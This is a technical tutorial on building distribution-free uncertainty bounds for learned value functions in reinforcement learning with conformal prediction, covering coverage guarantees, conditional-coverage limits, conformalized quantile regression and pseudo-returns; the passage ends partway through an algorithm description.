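# Distribution-free uncertainty bounds for learned value functions in reinforcement learning

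## Value functions, returns and what a bound can promise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents estimate how much future reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate, as when a robot chooses a turn or a treatment system recommends a drug. These estimates come from data and can be badly wrong. A distribution-free uncertainty bound puts a margin around the estimate, or only beneath it. The size of the margin is based on errors measured on data not used in training, and the bound holds with a stated probability whatever the distribution of those errors. The main technique for building such margins is conformal prediction, a statistical method whose basic form suits problems where each case is separate from the next. In reinforcement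 learning, the cases follow from one another and the agent's own choices affect which ones occur, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (a robot's position, a patient's condition), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: in every state it gives each action a probability. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return from a state is

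G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The return is random because the policy and the environment may both involve chance. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

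A small example shows how the quantities differ. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot is at a junction with two routes. Route A gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a door. On the next step, the robot receives 10 if the door is open, which has probability 0.9, and nothing if it is shut. The trip then ends. Route B gives an immediate reward of 9 and ends the trip. The value of being at the door is 9, so Q(junction, A) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, while Q(junction, B) = 9. For a policy that chooses each route with equal probability, V(junction) is 9.05. Although Q(junction, A) is 9.1, the return from a single trip along route A is either 10, if the door is open, or 1, if it is shut.

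### How a critic learns

The calculation for route A used the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. These equations, one for each state, can be solved directly if all the probabilities are known. Usually the probabilities are unknown and there are too many states to list, so a neural network, called the critic, estimates the value function. A hat marks its estimates, as in V̂ and Q̂.

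One way to train a critic is to wait until each trip ends and fit the estimate to the return that came out. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It takes a single observed step, from s to s′ with reward r, and moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + η [ r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate toward its target. Suppose the robot always takes route A, and the critic's current estimates are 4 for the junction and 6 for the door. The target for the junction is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.24. Using a target that is itself partly an estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from fragments of experience, but errors at later states pass back to earlier ones, shrunk only by γ. In this example, the door's estimate is 3 too low, so the junction's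 target is 2.7 too low.

Chen and colleagues prove a strong guarantee for this procedure when the critic is a table and a simulator supplies fresh samples for every state. With a suitable learning rate, the error falls below ε in every state at once, with high probability, after roughly S / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where S is the number of states and logarithmic factors are left out. Because 1 − γ is cubed, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required number of samples by a thousand. The result does not directly extend to neural critics; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks among the pitfalls of the field.

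An agent that learns while it acts can gather more data where it is uncertain, but an offline agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or the logs of a plant operated by people. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It usually differs from the target policy, which is the one whose value the critic has to estimate.

### Why the critic can be wrong

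Even a perfect critic would make errors. At the junction, it gives 9.1 for route A, so its signed error (predicted value minus realised return) is −0.9 on nine trips in ten and +8.1 on the tenth. More data would not reduce this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can in general reduce it. A critic whose network is too small or poorly trained may also misestimate the value function however many trips it learns from, and bootstrapping then spreads that error from one state to the next.

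Sparse data do the most harm when the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose mean rewards are 1 and 0 and whose observations carry standard normal noise. The dataset contains N − 1 observations of the better action and one of the worse. An agent that picks the action with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large N is, because the single observation of the worse action exceeds 1 about one time in six. More data on the better action don't change that probability.

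Overestimation gets worse as the number of actions grows. Suppose ten actions have equal value and each estimate is off by 1, either too high or too low depending on a separate coin toss. The errors average zero, yet the highest of the ten estimates is too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Q-learning, a widely used method for finding a good policy, uses this maximum in its bootstrapped target, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Two standard remedies are double Q-learning, which uses one estimate to pick the action and another to value it, and target networks, which change more slowly than the critic during training. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) says that in offline learning these remedies reduce the overestimation only slightly and do not remove its cause.

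The cause is that the data hardly contain some of the actions that the new policy would take. When the agent can act, such errors tend to be short-lived: it tries the overrated action, receives a poor reward, and the next update lowers the estimate. Offline there is no trial. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws the consequence that a policy able to produce unfamiliar actions with wrongly high Q-values will learn to produce them. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that estimates for such actions tend to carry the largest errors, which repeated temporal-difference updates then accumulate. (Hence the appeal of pessimism, which means acting on a lower bound of the estimate where the data may be too thin to trust it.)

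*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this failure is hard to notice. The states form a chain, and the data come from a policy that always takes action a. The target policy does the same except in the third state, where it takes action b. No observation updates the table entry for b in that state, so the entry keeps its random initial value, and temporal-difference learning copies that value, discounted, into the entries for the second and first states. With γ = 0.7, as in the paper's illustration, an initial error of 10 becomes an error of 7 in the second state and 4.9 in the first. Meanwhile the temporal difference on the recorded steps goes to zero, so an engineer who watched only the training loss could not tell that the critic had converged to the wrong values.

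### Uncertainty signals without a guarantee

The most common way to flag doubtful value estimates is to train an ensemble of a few critics from different random starting weights and use the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. Zanger and colleagues report that in practice this spread correlates well with the true error. The standard theory of wide networks describes ensembles exactly for ordinary regression but does not cover bootstrapped training. They extend it to bootstrapped training in the limit of infinitely wide networks, but their result characterises the ensemble's variance, which does not by itself give the probability that an interval contains the true value. *UNIQ* (2026), which proposes a conformal correction for offline learning, identifies the more practical problem that the scale of the spread depends on the task, so a spread of 2 may go with small errors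 in one problem and large ones in another.

An error that all the models share is harder to repair than a wrong scale. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three models to predict the next state in a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, then changed the simulation. When the floor became slippery, the physical prediction error grew to 2.79 times its former size, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 of its former level. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak attribute the failure to the models' inputs and how the models used them. None of the three used the block's response to earlier pushes, which is where the change in friction showed. The study tested only three dynamics models on a single task, so the numbers may not carry over to critics. The mechanism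 probably does, because spread measures how far models differ from each other, and an error common to all of them adds nothing to it.

Even when it is accurate, spread is also the wrong quantity for some purposes, because it doesn't measure how much returns vary between trips. With unlimited data on route A, well-fitted critics would all predict 9.1 and the spread would be zero, but one trip in ten would still return 1.

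Distributional reinforcement learning addresses that gap by training the critic to represent the distribution of the return, for example through a list of its quantiles. The 5th and 95th percentiles then give a nominal 90 per cent interval, but it may not contain 90 per cent of returns. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, note that even with finitely many states and actions, quantile temporal-difference learning converges to a limit that need not be the true return distribution. With continuous states, the result depends on how well the chosen model fits.

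Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over environments or value functions and update it on the data. The theory is sound, as Zanger and colleagues say, but the exact posterior is generally intractable, and bootstrapping complicates the guarantees of methods that work on values directly. Even an exact posterior depends on its prior and model. If either is wrong, an interval with 90 per cent posterior probability can miss the true value far more than 10 per cent of the time.

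### What "distribution-free" means

The property that all these signals lack is coverage, the probability that an interval holds for a new case. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the usual requirement as

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where X describes the new case (here a state, perhaps with an action), Y is the outcome still to be observed, C(X) is the interval, and α is the miss rate that the user allows. A method is distribution-free if it meets the requirement whatever distribution the data come from. Conformal prediction does so for any sample size and any predictive model, with no normal errors, no smoothness and no assumption that the critic is anywhere near the truth. Its simplest version takes the critic's errors on a calibration set, data kept apart from training, and uses a high quantile of them as the margin. A bad critic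 therefore costs width: the interval around its estimate may be too wide to be useful, or even infinite, but it still covers at the promised rate.

The guarantee is called marginal coverage because it is an average over new cases and calibration sets. If nine cases in ten come from familiar states and one from a rare, dangerous state, intervals that always hold in the familiar states and never hold in the dangerous one still have 90 per cent coverage.

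The remaining assumption about the data is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. These variables depend on each other, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

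Data from reinforcement learning often fail this test. Gan and colleagues point out that successive steps of a trajectory depend on each other, that the distribution of visited states shifts over time, and that the behaviour policy differs from the target policy. "Distribution-free" therefore means only that the distribution may have any shape. A calibration set drawn from one policy's trajectories still needs further correction before it can support a guarantee about another policy.

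Intervals also differ in what they are meant to contain. A prediction interval contains one new outcome, such as the return G of the next trip, with probability at least 1 − α. A confidence interval contains a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the mean V(s), in at least a fraction 1 − α of repetitions of the whole procedure, including data collection. With plenty of data, a confidence interval for the value of route A might run from 9.0 to 9.2, even though no trip has a return in that range. A 95 per cent prediction interval for the same route has to include both 1 and 10, however much data there are. Chen and colleagues describe confidence sets for the value function of a critic in table form, trained on independent samples. They average the successive estimates and treat the error of that average as approximately normal, which requires a large enough sample. Split conformal prediction,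 the calibration-set method described above, yields prediction intervals when the calibration set records realised returns.

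## How a residual quantile becomes a bound

Split conformal prediction needs only a trained critic, a calibration set and one sorting operation. A short counting argument about ranks proves that its bounds have the intended coverage on average over calibration sets and states, but coverage can still be poor for a particular calibration set or state.

### The procedure

The engineer first divides the data. One part trains the critic, which then stays fixed. Each of the n held-out cases receives a nonconformity score, a number that grows with the size of the miss. The simplest choice is the absolute error

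Sᵢ = | V̂(Xᵢ) − Gᵢ |

where Xᵢ is the state in which case i begins and Gᵢ is the return that followed. The engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one of rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score, written q̂, is the margin, and the interval for a new state x runs from V̂(x) − q̂ to V̂(x) + q̂.

The calibration cases have to be held out from training because a model usually fits its training data too closely, so its training errors understate its errors on new cases. Milder forms of reuse also break the guarantee, so choosing between models requires separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set and then uses the same set to compute the margin.

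In reinforcement learning, the engineer must also decide what counts as a case. Neighbouring states on a trajectory tend to have similar errors, so they are not independent measurements. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate a learned value function that estimates how far a system will stay from failure. They pick one state at random from each recorded trajectory, which gives one score per trajectory.

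Suppose that a delivery robot's critic made these signed errors on 19 held-out trips:

−2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12

With α = 0.2, the required rank is 20 × 0.8 = 16. The absolute errors in order are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, and the 16th is 7. If the critic predicts a return of 30 for the next trip, the interval runs from 23 to 37. It extends much further above the prediction than it needs to, since this critic overestimated on 16 of the 19 trips and never underestimated by more than 2. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the errors, which a signed score would keep.

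### Why the rank gives coverage

Once the new trip is over, we can compute its score too. The critic was fixed before anyone computed a score, so if the n + 1 trips are exchangeable, their scores are too. If we also assume for now that no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking.

The interval covers the new return exactly when the new score is no larger than q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score. This in turn happens exactly when the new score ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1. If it does, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so q̂ lies above it. If it does not, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q̂ is one of them. Hence

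P( Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ ) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example this is 16/20, or 0.80. Rounding up raises the coverage above the target by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties, such as those among the rounded errors above, can only raise it further. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the critic.

The "+1" is there because the new score takes a place in the ranking. Nineteen scores leave 20 gaps where a twentieth can fall, and 16 of those gaps lie below the 16th score. Angelopoulos and colleagues equivalently describe the margin as the smallest one that keeps the miss rate within α when the unseen case is counted in advance as a miss. A margin of 7 misses three of the 19 trips (those with errors of 8, 9 and 12). Counting the unseen trip as a miss makes four out of 20, exactly the allowed fifth. A margin of 6 would make it five out of 20, which is over the limit.

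Without the correction, an engineer with 20 trips instead of 19 would take the 80th percentile, which is the 16th smallest error, and get coverage of only 16/21, about 76 per cent. With the correction, the engineer would take the 17th and get about 81 per cent. With thousands of trips the difference hardly matters.

The correction also sets a minimum for n. A score of rank k exists only if k ≤ n, which works out as

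n ≥ 1/α − 1

A finite margin requires at least 4 calibration trips for α = 0.2, 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. With exactly that many trips, the margin is the largest error in the calibration set. With fewer, the margin is infinite by convention, so the interval still has its coverage but contains every possible return. An engineer who can tolerate one miss in a thousand therefore needs at least 999 calibration trips for a finite margin, however good the critic is.

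The guarantee covers one new case. If the same 19 errors set the margin for two new trips, the first trip's error falls within the margin with probability 16/20. If it does, 17 of the 21 gaps around the 20 sorted errors lie below the margin, so the second trip's error also falls within it with probability 17/21. The probability that both trips are covered is therefore 0.65. For ten trips it drops to 0.16, so some misses are likely when an agent uses the bound repeatedly.

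### Coverage with the calibration set in hand

The 0.80 coverage is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. That set fixes the margin, and the actual coverage is the share of all future trips whose error stays within it. If the 19 calibration trips happened to be easy, the margin is too small and will stay too small however many trips follow.

How much this coverage varies is known exactly when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Replace every score by its percentile in the true error distribution. The percentiles of independent draws are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean is 1 − α and the standard deviation is

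√( α(1 − α) / (n + 2) )

For errors like those in the example, but without ties, coverage follows a Beta(16, 4) distribution across calibration sets, with mean 0.80 and standard deviation about 0.09. About 46 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 0.80, and 13 per cent give coverage below 0.70. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(900, 100) and the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which for α = 0.1 typically puts coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. That many separate trips can be hard to collect on a physical robot. Tabbara and colleagues warn that coverage for their fixed calibration set may lie below the nominal level.

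A stronger guarantee limits the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. It is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and it has two parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the coverage for future cases must be at least 1 − α:

P( P( Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ | calibration set ) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that split conformal prediction meets this requirement if the engineer runs it at a stricter miss rate, α − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). This method is simple but wastes data. For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the stricter rate is positive only if n is at least 29, so the method cannot use the 19 trips.

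An exact binomial calculation does better, and Vovk gives that version too. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) applies it to one-step decision problems. The method finds the largest m for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most m with probability no greater than δ, then takes the score of rank n − m. If the true miss rate were 0.2, the probability of at most one miss in 19 trips would be 0.083, and of at most two, 0.237. So for δ = 0.1, m is 1, the rank is 18 and the margin is 9 instead of 7. For δ = 0.05, the method takes the largest error, 12. For δ = 0.01, no finite margin suffices, because a margin with a true miss rate of 0.2 would still produce no misses in 19 trips 1.4 per cent of the time.

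These results require independent cases, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. For example, if we shuffle a fixed pool of 20 trips, calibrate on the first 19 and treat the last as the new case, the average coverage is still 0.80. But the first 19 trips determine which trip is left, so the coverage for any given calibration set is either 1 or 0.

PAC-type guarantees also depend on splitting the data. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by retraining the model on the data plus the new case, once for every candidate outcome. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that finite-sample PAC-type results were then known only for split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction can fail badly by this standard. They construct a contrived score for which roughly a fraction α of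 all datasets gives no coverage at all. This matters little in practice for a neural critic, because retraining it for every candidate return would take far too much computation.

### Where the misses fall

The second average is over states. Suppose that five of the robot's 19 trips were on wet floors and had errors of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12, while the other fourteen were on dry floors. The margin of 7 covers all fourteen dry trips and only two of the five wet ones. Nothing in the guarantee prevents this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions hold for 95 per cent of patients but never for those under 25. A learned critic is prone to this pattern because it has seen little of the rare states, so its largest errors tend to occur there. (An agent that chooses actions by their estimates adds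 a further problem, since it favours the overrated ones.)

One would like the guarantee to hold state by state:

P( G ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α for every state x

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, treats coverage that holds for each observation as the natural basis for a cautious decision about that observation, and points out that conformal prediction guarantees only the weaker property of coverage on average across observations. The stronger guarantee is easy to get with a handful of discrete states, by calibrating each state separately. If states are continuous, such as positions, speeds or camera images, no method can achieve it and still give informative bounds.

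Suppose a method satisfies the state-by-state requirement for every possible distribution of the data. Vovk, adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman, proves that wherever states are continuously distributed, so that no single state has positive probability, the method must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every state. One could do as well by ignoring the data and returning the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

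The proof alters the world in a way the data would almost never reveal. For any state x and any return y, however extreme, suppose that with a tiny probability ε a trip starts exactly at x and returns exactly y, and that trips are otherwise unchanged. In the altered world, x has positive probability and its return is certainly y, so the method's set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But n trips in the altered world include none of the added trips with probability at least 1 − nε, and in that case they look just like trips in the original world. The set at x therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε in the original world too. Since ε can be as small as one likes and y was arbitrary, the set at x must contain each possible return with probability at least 1 − α.

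A method that protects against the trap everywhere must return useless intervals even where returns vary smoothly from state to state. Assuming smoothness would rule out the trap, but the guarantee would no longer be distribution-free. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for intervals meant to contain a conditional mean or median, which matter here because V(s) is a conditional mean.

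A compromise is to require coverage in every group of states that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases (δ here measures the size of a group, not the risk of a bad calibration set). A crude way to get this is to run the ordinary method with a miss rate of αδ. Even if every miss fell within one group of size δ, the miss rate there would be only α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means replacing 95 per cent intervals with 99.5 per cent intervals everywhere. Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups may have any shape, no method can give meaningfully shorter intervals on average. They suggest restricting the groups, for instance to sets of similar patients, since a patient cares how accurate predictions are for people like themselves.

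### Margins that vary with the state

The simplest restriction is to name a few groups in advance. For each group g, the engineer takes the n_g calibration scores that belong to it and computes a separate margin q̂_g, the score of rank

⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Cases within a group are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies within the group and gives coverage of at least 1 − α for new cases from it. In the robot example, the margin for dry floors is the 12th smallest of their 14 scores, which is 5, and the margin for wet floors is the largest of their five scores, which is 12. Compared with the common margin of 7, this makes the bound tighter on dry floors and, as it should be, much looser on wet floors.

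Separate margins require more data, because each group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases of its own. With three wet trips instead of five, the wet margin at α = 0.2 would be infinite. The engineer also has to define the groups without looking at the calibration errors, or exchangeability is lost. Vovk notes that different categories may call for different miss rates. A robot might need α = 0.05 near a staircase, which requires at least 19 calibration trips there, and α = 0.2 in an empty corridor.

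Scaled scores avoid hard boundaries between groups. They divide each error by u(x), an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is in state x:

s(x, G) = | V̂(x) − G | / u(x)

The interval is then V̂(x) ± q̂ u(x). The scale u has to come from the training data and may be an estimated standard deviation of the return, a second model's prediction of the error size, or the spread of an ensemble. If u is 1 on dry floors and 2 on wet ones, the 16th smallest scaled score in the example is 5, so the margins are 5 and 10. These cover 13 of the 14 dry trips and 4 of the 5 wet ones.

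Calibration corrects one weakness of ensembles, that their spread has no fixed relation to the size of the errors. If the spread were twice as large everywhere, the scores and q̂ would be half as large and the interval would not change. But calibration cannot correct a spread that is small in states where the errors are large. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing task, margins scaled by the models' disagreement would shrink on the slippery floor, where they should widen. If slippery trips were as common in calibration as in use, average coverage would still hold, but the misses would be concentrated on the slippery floor. Angelopoulos and Bates also object that a standard deviation need not be proportional to the error quantile set by the user's α.

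They prefer conformalized quantile regression, which estimates those quantiles directly. Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). The engineer trains a model to predict a lower and an upper quantile of the return in each state, t̂_lo(x) and t̂_hi(x), usually at the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. For a quantile of level γ, the training loss for a prediction t and an outcome y is

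γ(y − t) if y > t, and (1 − γ)(t − y) otherwise

With γ = 0.9, predicting one unit too low costs nine times as much as predicting one unit too high. The average loss is therefore smallest when 90 per cent of outcomes lie below the prediction. The fitted quantiles may still be wrong, so calibration corrects them, using the score

s(x, G) = max{ t̂_lo(x) − G, G − t̂_hi(x) }

The residual is the signed distance from the return to the nearer end of the predicted interval, positive if the return lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. The final interval is [ t̂_lo(x) − q̂, t̂_hi(x) + q̂ ], where q̂ is the residual quantile.

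Suppose the predicted quantiles for some state are 20 and 34. A return of 36 scores 2, a return of 17 scores 3 and a return of 30 scores −4. If the calibration scores give q̂ = 1.5, the interval for that state widens to between 18.5 and 35.5. If the predicted intervals were too wide and q̂ is −1, it narrows to between 21 and 33. The interval need not be centred on the critic's estimate, so it can fit skewed returns. A distributional critic already outputs quantiles of the return, and calibration can make its nominal 80 per cent interval cover 80 per cent of returns on average.

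Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the method typically gave tighter intervals than a close competitor on simulated and real data. Both methods approach the best possible width in large samples, but only under additional assumptions. The width of the intervals and the evenness of their coverage depend on how well the quantile model fits. Coverage is again guaranteed for any model only on average over states.

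Even coverage can be guaranteed only across groups chosen in advance, so the engineer has to measure how coverage varies across any others. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing coverage on further held-out cases separately for each group of interest and reporting the lowest figure. If the relevant groups are unknown, they suggest grouping the cases by interval width and checking whether coverage drops at any width. This second check requires margins that vary between states, because a constant margin makes every interval the same width. Both checks need enough cases in each group to be reliable. With 20 cases and true coverage of 0.90, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a reading of 0.80 would be weak evidence of a problem.

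## Which error to measure: returns, pseudo-returns and Bellman residuals

An engineer can't measure a critic's error directly, because V(s) is an average over all the trips that could follow from s, and a recorded trip shows only one of them. The engineer can instead compare the critic's estimate with one of three substitutes: the complete return of a trip, a pseudo-return that adds a few observed rewards to a model's guess about the rest, or a one-step target made of a single reward and the critic's own next estimate. The error against the one-step target is the Bellman residual. Split conformal prediction works with any of the three, but the resulting bound covers the substitute, which can be far from V(s).

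### Complete returns

The examples so far have used complete returns, also called Monte Carlo returns, from trips recorded to their end. A bound calibrated on them covers the return of the next trip.

Suppose a robot takes a parcel to a customer who is at home half the time. The trip returns 100 if the customer is there and 0 if not, so the value is 50. Even if the critic's estimate is exactly 50, its absolute error against the return is 50 on every trip, so the margin is 50 and the 90 per cent interval is 0 to 100. A narrower interval would exclude 0 or 100 and miss at least half the trips.

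A second customer is always at home, so every trip there returns 100, but the critic predicts 50 for this customer too. The absolute error is again 50 on every trip, and the interval again runs from 0 to 100. In the first case the critic is perfect and the whole error is chance. In the second there is no chance at all, and the critic is wrong by half the true value. The signed error on any trip is the sum of both parts:

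V̂(s) − G = [ V̂(s) − V(s) ] + [ V(s) − G ]

The first bracket is the critic's value error, and the second is the randomness of a single episode's return. A bound on the return covers both, so a wide bound is not evidence of a bad critic. The return is the right quantity to bound for someone who cares about the next episode, such as a patient about to start a treatment. An engineer who wants to know whether the critic correctly ranks two actions by their mean returns needs a different quantity.

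### When a return interval also contains the value

An interval wide enough for a noisy return often also contains the return's mean. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) study calibration on labels that differ at random from the truth. A return can be treated as such a label because it is the value plus noise. In one experiment, they calibrated an image classifier on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5 per cent of the images. Prediction sets with a target coverage of 90 per cent contained the majority label about 93 per cent of the time. Noise usually spreads the scores out, which raises their upper quantile and makes the sets larger than the clean labels require.

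For conformalized quantile regression, Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage of the clean label still holds if the noise is symmetric with a single peak and the fitted quantiles lie on the correct sides of the median. The noise in returns can easily be asymmetric. Suppose that the return is 0 with probability 0.95 and 1,000 with probability 0.05, so the value is 50, and that the critic predicts 0. With a large calibration set, the 90 per cent margin is almost certainly 0. The interval is then the single point 0, which contains 95 per cent of returns but never the value. The value error in a state cannot exceed the mean absolute return error there, but it can exceed a quantile of that error, because rare large returns can shift the mean without changing the quantile. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, for any real noise, there is a score function for which calibrating on noisy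 labels lowers coverage of the clean label. They regard such cases as pathological, but such cases are less unusual in reinforcement learning, where a task may give a reward only on rare successes.

### Labels for the mean

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous states and one return per state, any interval that contains V(s) with probability 1 − α for every distribution must also contain the next return with probability 1 − α. In this setting, no other method can produce a narrower distribution-free interval for V(s) by excluding the noise in the returns.

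The proof constructs a very long list of trips, each from a different state, and a world that produces trips only by drawing from this list. In that world each state has only one possible return, which is also its value, so a valid interval for the value must contain the return. A sample of ordinary size would almost never include the same trip twice and would look just like a sample from the real world, so the method must cover returns there too. Informally, scattered returns may come from a smooth value function with noise or a jagged one without noise, and it is impossible to tell which from data without repeated states.

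They also bound the width. If returns lie between a and b and have variance of at least σ² in every state, the expected total length of the interval is at least

2(1 − α) σ² / (b − a)

If every state resembled the first customer's, with returns of 0 and 100 equally likely, σ² would be 2,500 and a 90 per cent interval for the value would have to average at least 45 in length. More trips would not lower this minimum, because the formula does not include the number of trips.

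Repeated trips from the same state do help. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average Ḡ of m independent returns from s satisfies

| Ḡ − V(s) | ≤ (b − a) √( ln(2/β) / 2m )

with probability at least 1 − β. For returns between 0 and 100 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 12 with 100 trips and 5 with 600. The range has to be known in advance, because Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without one even an interval for a single overall mean has infinite expected length. Bounded rewards supply it: if they lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A prediction interval for the next return needs no such range.

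Averaging thus gives a usable label for the mean when the engineer can restart the system in the same state many times, as with a simulator. The engineer picks calibration states at random, runs m trips from each and takes | V̂(s) − Ḡ | as the score. With probability at least 1 − α, the margin q̂ covers the same quantity in a new state, whether or not anyone runs the m trips there. Adding the Hoeffding term h, which is 5 in the example, gives

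P( | V̂(s) − V(s) | ≤ q̂ + h ) ≥ 1 − α − β

With α = β = 0.1, 600 trips from each of 100 calibration states would give a bound on the value error with 80 per cent coverage. These 60,000 trips would take little compute in many simulators but would be infeasible with patients.

Fewer repeats can be enough if the aim is an average error rather than a label for each state. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, consider n observations spread evenly over M possible states. Intervals for the mean can narrow as data accumulate only if M is much smaller than n², because otherwise hardly any state occurs twice. With 10,000 trips, the limit is around 100 million states, so most states may be absent from the data.

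For a state with exactly two returns, the statistic that Lee and Barber use reduces to the product of the two signed errors. The expected value of this product is the squared value error, because the luck of one trip is independent of the luck of the other and cancels on average. This cancellation requires at least two returns per state. Suppose the critic predicts 60 for the first customer, and each error is 60 or −40 with equal probability. The product is 3,600 a quarter of the time, 1,600 a quarter of the time and −2,400 otherwise. Its average is 100, the square of the value error of 10.

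If states never recur and there is no simulator, the engineer can group the states beforehand and apply the Hoeffding interval to each group's average return. This gives a valid interval for the group's average value, though the values of individual states in the group may differ widely.

### Returns that never finish

Many tasks have no natural end, and the recording stops after T steps. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the missing part of the return is at most γᵀ r_max / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, this is 36.6 after 100 steps and 0.66 after 500, compared with a largest possible return of 100. With long recordings, the engineer can calibrate on the truncated returns and add this bound to the upper end of the interval. The lower end needs no change, since the missing rewards cannot lower the return. The correction is too large to be useful for short recordings and for states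 late in a long recording, because too few observed steps follow the state.

Gan and colleagues fill in the missing part from a model. They train a distributional critic and define the k-step pseudo-return as

G̃ₖ(S_t) = R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_{t+k−1} + γᵏ G̃(S_{t+k})

The first k terms of the pseudo-return are observed rewards. The last term is a random draw from the learned return distribution at the state reached after k steps. A draw is better than the mean because the mean would remove the randomness that remains after step k. If S_{t+k} were the first customer's door, for example, using the mean of 50 would make the outcome look certain when the real return is either 0 or 100.

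The algorithm for a policy evaluated on its own data runs as follows:

1. Split the recorded steps into training and calibration parts. Fit the distributional critic on the training part and take the mean of its distribution as V̂.
2. Estimate how much more common each state is among the starting states of new trips than among the calibration states. (The same importance weights, extended to actions, handle data from another policy.)
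3. Draw a subsample of l calibration segments, each k steps long, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Compute the pseudo-returns and the absolute errors | V̂ − G̃ₖ |, and take the error of rank ⌈l(1 − αξ)⌉ as the margin. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the third step B times, which gives B intervals around the same estimate.
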